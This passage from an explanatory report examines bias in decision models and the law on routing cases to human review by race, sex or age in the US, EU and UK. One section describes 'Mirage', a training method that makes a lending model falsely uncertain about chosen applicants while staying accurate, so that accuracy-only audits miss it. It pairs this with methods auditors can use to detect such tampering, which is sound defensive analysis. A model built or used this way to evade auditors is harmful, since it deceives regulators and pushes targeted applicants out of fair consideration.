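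People may also disagree about whether a gap is bias. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The difference disappears after accounting for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on these because of discrimination elsewhere. Some would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, and others would call it biased because it adds to racial inequality. The paper argues against imposing an egalitarian definition on people who don't share it. A deployer has to choose a measure, but it can publish its choice and its reasons.

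### When uncertainty becomes a pretext

An institution can use review to turn people away without openly refusing them. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a dishonest lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but knows that rejecting them could attract regulators' attention. The lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a review so complicated or demanding that many give up.

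The paper also shows how the lender could build this into the model. A method called Mirage adds a term to the training process that makes the model less confident about whichever applicants the lender chooses but keeps its answers accurate, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

An auditor can compare the model's confidence with its actual errors. If a lender's model reports 60% confidence for applicants from one district but its predictions for them are correct 95% of the time, the reported uncertainty is far too high. The auditor needs cases with known outcomes for this check, and the lender shouldn't select them. A mismatch doesn't prove bad intent, because an honest developer can calibrate a model badly.

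The outcomes of the reviews can reveal a pretext too. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups go to review, but 10% of one group and 50% of the other give up. If the lender approves 60% of those who complete the review, it makes 54 loans to the first group and 30 to the second. The approval rates are equal only because they leave out the people who gave up.

A lender could use human review to slow down applicants it doesn't want, and this is easier when the deployer can choose the confidence threshold. The method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* leaves less room for this abuse because abstention doesn't depend on a confidence threshold that the deployer picks. A group-based rule is easier to inspect than a hidden change in confidence, since it states which group it affects, but a lender could still abuse it. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the lender to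 show that the model does worse for the group, set a deadline for each review, and report how many people in each group withdraw before getting a decision.

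## Is it lawful to use race, sex or age to decide who gets human review?

If a clinic knows its model misses more cancers on dark skin and does nothing, patients with dark skin can complain under equality law that it gave them a worse test. But if it sends their cases to a dermatologist, someone can complain under the same law that it sorted patients by skin colour.

Suppose the example clinic has a dermatologist recheck every all-clear the model gives to a patient with darker skin. In the UK and the EU, this is probably lawful if the clinic can show that the gap is real and that the dermatologist's review reduces it. In the United States it is a serious legal risk, because almost every hospital must meet a very strict test for any use of race. No court in the three systems seems to have ruled on such a policy, so lawyers must argue from cases about university admissions, job tests and police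 cameras.

Sex and age are usually easier to defend than race.

| | Race or skin colour | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strictest test, for public bodies and anyone who takes federal money | Public bodies need a very strong reason, and biology can supply one | Allowed if the programme needs it to operate normally |
| European Union | Lawful if patients' situations differ, or if national law allows the measure | Physical differences can justify different care | No EU-wide ban outside employment |
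| United Kingdom | Lawful if patients' situations differ, or as proportionate positive action | Same as for race | Lawful if proportionate |

### The American rule on decision tools

The main US rule for hospitals is section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal regulations. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers any provider paid by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

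The rule applies to any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. As set out in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), it creates three duties:

- The provider must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
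- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Providers had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the second and third duties.

The clinic has two such tools, the model and the routing rule. The routing rule counts because the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) includes even flowcharts, and the routing rule plainly uses an input that measures skin colour. The model is a harder case because it receives a photograph that shows skin colour but has no field for race. When HHS explained its regulation in the Federal Register (2024), it did not require providers to find every tool that measures a protected trait indirectly. But it expects a provider that knows, or should know, that a tool could discriminate to consult public sources or ask the developer. That applies to a clinic that has measured a 35-point gap, because it knows its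 model could discriminate.

HHS judges case by case whether a provider's efforts to identify tools were reasonable. It may consider the provider's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer warned it about discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. HHS declined to prescribe any particular remedy. Its examples include monitoring, staff training, and dropping a kidney-function equation under which Black patients had to be sicker than others to get the same care. A second read would fit among these, though HHS didn't mention one.

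HHS declined some commenters' request to exempt tools designed to improve health equity. It explained that providers may use tools to address disparities only if that use isn't itself prohibited discrimination. It also called race "highly suspect" as an input, while age is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

In 2024, HHS expected hospitals to learn about a tool's inputs partly through separate rules that required developers of certified health software to disclose them. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that HHS eased its certification rules in October 2026. A hospital would be wise to write the disclosures it needs into its contract with the developer.

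### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list 92.210 among those parts and confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

In July 2026, HHS made a change that matters more for routing. It removed the ban on practices with unintended discriminatory effects, which US lawyers call *disparate impact*, from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Justice Department had done the same with its own rules in December 2025.

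HHS also deleted a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they weren't serving adequately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The provision was probably the closest the federal rules came to expressly permitting the clinic's second read.

The July change did not amend 92.210, but the Section 1557 rule requires providers to follow HHS's Title VI rules, so lawyers can disagree about whether 92.210 still covers unintended racial gaps. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 follows a disparate-impact model. A federal appeals court read Section 1557 more narrowly in a 2019 disability case, *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee*, holding that it uses the standard of whichever older law covers the trait, which for race is Title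 VI.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex, it held that knowing a policy will hurt a group is different from adopting the policy for that reason. A claim of intentional race discrimination is therefore unlikely to succeed against a clinic that merely ignores its model's performance gap, though HHS will consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. But a patient whose cancer the clinic missed could sue for negligence, and the clinic's own record of a 40% miss rate would help her case.

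### The stricter American test for race

Under the US Constitution, a public body that classifies people by race must pass *strict scrutiny*, which means showing that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court applies this test even when the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. Private hospitals that take federal money face the same test through Title VI, as Harvard did in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended most use of race in university admissions.

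The clinic compares fairly well with Harvard on tailoring. The Court criticised Harvard's racial categories as imprecise, its goals as impossible to measure and its programme as having no end point. To do better, the clinic would have to show that:

- the gap is current and larger than chance would explain
- the dermatologist finds cancers that the model missed, about 11 of the 16 in the earlier example
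- the category fits the cause, because pigment changes how a lesion looks in a photograph
- alternatives that ignore colour would fail or cost far too much
- a test with a fixed pass mark can end the review.

The fourth point is the most open to legal challenge. Giving every all-clear a second read would avoid classifying anyone by race, sex or age, but it would take 7,639 reads a year instead of 784. A court might still require a wealthy hospital to pay for them.

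It is also uncertain whether the clinic has a compelling interest. In the Harvard case, the Court wrote that its precedents had identified only two such interests: remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The Court did not rule on medical safety. Catching cancers seems at least as important as preventing a riot, but no court has accepted that argument for a rule like this.

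When antiviral drugs were scarce during the Covid-19 pandemic, New York's guidance counted being non-White or Hispanic as a risk factor that could give a patient priority. In *Roberts v. Bassett* (2022), a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge without deciding whether the guidance was lawful, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it harmed them. A patient with light skin might have the same difficulty in suing the clinic, since the model finds 95% of cancers in her group. She would have a better claim if she had asked for a second read and the clinic had refused because it was saving the appointments for others.

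The Supreme Court addressed the conflict between ignoring a gap and correcting it by race in an employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates did much better than Black ones. The Court held that before an employer can discard results for this reason, it needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The case doesn't govern hospitals, and the clinic would struggle to claim that it fears disparate-impact liability under Title VI now that HHS has removed it. But *Ricci* suggests that a vague worry about bias will not justify a race-based response.

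Using sex or age carries less legal risk than using race. A public body that treats the sexes differently needs an "exceedingly persuasive" justification, and the Supreme Court has accepted some rules based on biological differences. The Section 1557 rule also bans treating patients differently by sex in a way that causes anyone more than minimal harm. A quick second read for men with breast cancer would probably meet both standards. For age, the law allows distinctions that a programme reasonably needs for its normal operation, and HHS accepts evidence that age is clinically relevant.

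### Equality law and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare and bans *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. A hospital generally can't defend direct discrimination by giving a good reason for it. But it can argue that patients with dark skin and patients with light skin aren't in comparable situations, because the model's all-clears are less reliable on dark skin.

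EU legislators accepted this reasoning for sex. In the preamble to a 2004 directive on goods and services, they stated that differences in healthcare resulting from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination. There is no similar passage for race, and the Court of Justice of the EU has not decided the point. The race directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin, so a hospital should check what its national law allows.

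Doing nothing about a model's worse performance for some groups is riskier in the EU than in the United States. The directive also bans *indirect discrimination*, even when it is unintentional. This occurs when a rule that is the same for everyone puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A clinic that used the same model for every patient without human review would have to explain why it rejected a relatively inexpensive second read.

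The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet. According to Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The trade association Leaseurope reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include those for hiring, credit and law enforcement, and regulated products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

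Once the duties apply, developers must examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, state how accurate a system is for particular groups. They must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. These provisions neither require nor forbid group-based routing. But if the instructions for a skin-cancer tool require a second read for patients with dark skin, the hospital must provide one.

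The Act requires one double check, for systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometrics. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The check applies to every match, whatever the person's race, so it avoids the problem of classifying people by race.

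### Positive action and the equality duty in the United Kingdom

In England, Wales and Scotland, the Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination by service providers. Race includes colour under the Act, and a good motive is no defence to direct race discrimination. As in the EU, the clinic could argue that patients' situations are materially different because the model is less reliable for some groups. Section 158, on *positive action*, gives the clinic a firmer legal basis.

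Section 158 lets an organisation take proportionate steps to help people who share a protected trait if it reasonably thinks they suffer a disadvantage connected to that trait or have different needs. The steps must aim to overcome the disadvantage or meet the needs. In *R (Z) v Hackney* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld a charity's policy of giving Orthodox Jewish families priority for its housing, even though in practice this excluded other families from those homes. The clinic's rule disadvantages other patients much less. The clinic would have to show its evidence of the gap, explain why it chose a second read over the alternatives, and keep the review no wider or longer than necessary.

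The case for lawfulness is weaker if the review itself harms the group. If a dermatologist took six weeks to check each all-clear, or found none of the missed cancers, patients with darker skin would wait longer for no benefit, and they could then bring the discrimination claim.

Ignoring the model's worse performance on dark skin could be indirect discrimination, unless the clinic could justify doing so as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Not knowing why the model does worse would not be a defence. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had lower pass rates on a promotion test, for reasons nobody could identify. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not the reason for it.

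Under the *public sector equality duty*, public bodies such as NHS trusts and police forces must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty governs how they make decisions and doesn't require a particular result.

The leading AI case is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), about live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though there was no clear evidence that it was. The force had pointed out that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not think this was enough, noting that people also make identification mistakes. A trust therefore can't skip testing just because it has a second read. It should test the model by group, test the reviewers as well,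 and record how the results shaped its decision.

The NHS's second read for black and brown skin suggests that British health bodies consider such a rule acceptable, but no court has ruled on it. A trust that follows the recommendation still has to meet the equality duty itself.

### Using race and health data at the moment of decision

European data protection law distinguishes between testing a model for bias and using a person's race to make a decision about them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), health data and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin are *special category data*, which organisations may use only on listed grounds. Age and sex are not special category data, so the GDPR restricts their use less.

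The AI Act originally gave developers of high-risk systems a limited permission to use such data in testing to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for certain bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). UK law similarly permits the use of such data to monitor equality, but expressly excludes decisions about a particular person. Neither permission lets the clinic look up a patient's ethnicity to route her case.

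The clinic needs a separate legal ground for routing. Both the GDPR and its UK version allow health professionals to use special category data where it is necessary for diagnosis or care. The clinic would have to explain why it needs skin tone to interpret the model's answer safely, and it should not collect more detail than that requires. A bank can't rely on the healthcare ground, so it would usually need explicit consent to send loan applicants to a human reviewer because of their ethnicity, and consent is hard to rely on when the applicant needs the loan. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race in any part of a credit transaction, so a slower manual process for one race would be very hard to defend.

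The law on automated decisions raises a different problem, about the patients who don't get a second read. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It also needs suitable safeguards, which usually include a way to get a human involved and contest the decision. The UK's rules, rewritten by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, are looser for ordinary data but keep similar limits for health data.

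An all-clear that ends an urgent cancer investigation probably counts as a significant decision, though courts haven't confirmed this for medical triage. If it does count, the clinic must meet these conditions for the 6,855 patients with light skin whom the model clears without a dermatologist's review. Giving one group a second read doesn't remove other patients' right to ask for human review.

The second reader must also actually review the case. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's calculation of a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The test in UK law is likewise whether a person was meaningfully involved. A dermatologist who clicks through 80 all-clears without opening the photographs would not satisfy either test.

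### Whether skin tone or a confidence score changes the answer

Routing cases on something other than race may help a deployer avoid the problem, depending on which factor it uses and why it chose that factor.

| What sends a case to the dermatologist | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded race or ethnicity | Strict scrutiny | Uses a protected trait directly |
| Graded skin tone | Probably strict scrutiny, but the category fits the cause better | Colour counts as race in the UK, and probably also in the EU |
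| Lesion on the palm or sole | Lawful unless chosen in order to target a race | Lawful if any disadvantage to a group is justified |
| Low confidence, same threshold for everyone | Same as above | Same as above |
| Low confidence, threshold set by skin tone | Same as graded skin tone | Same as graded skin tone |

Using skin tone to decide who gets human review does not avoid discrimination law, because both the US and UK statutes list "colour" alongside race. But skin tone matches the cause of the errors more closely than recorded ethnicity does, so a rule based on it is easier to defend as narrowly tailored or proportionate.

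A confidence score is the safest choice legally, since the same rule applies to everyone. In the EU and UK, the clinic would still have to justify the rule if it made patients in one group wait longer for no benefit, or if it missed the model's errors about a group because those errors had high confidence scores. In the United States, a racial gap in review rates would rarely be enough for a claim under Title VI, but choosing a score *because* it selects patients of a particular race would be intentional discrimination.

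Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group means classifying people by group again. In US employment law, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on job tests. The ban doesn't cover medicine, but it shows how an American court might view a model that applies a stricter threshold to one group.

The EU's Court of Justice has reached different results in cases about proxies for ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded extra proof of identity from a Danish citizen because he was born in Bosnia. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, since country of birth doesn't by itself determine ethnic origin. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them. The Court held that this could be direct discrimination if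 the company did it because of the residents' ethnic origin, even though the rule applied by address.

Some scholars dispute the usual reading of US, British and European law. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that US law doesn't always forbid using race inside an algorithm to make it more accurate for each group. That view would help the clinic, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that British and European courts should treat some biased algorithms as direct discrimination, even if no protected trait is an input. If courts agreed, a deployer could no longer defend such a model as a proportionate way to save money, and leaving a known accuracy gap without human review would become much riskier.
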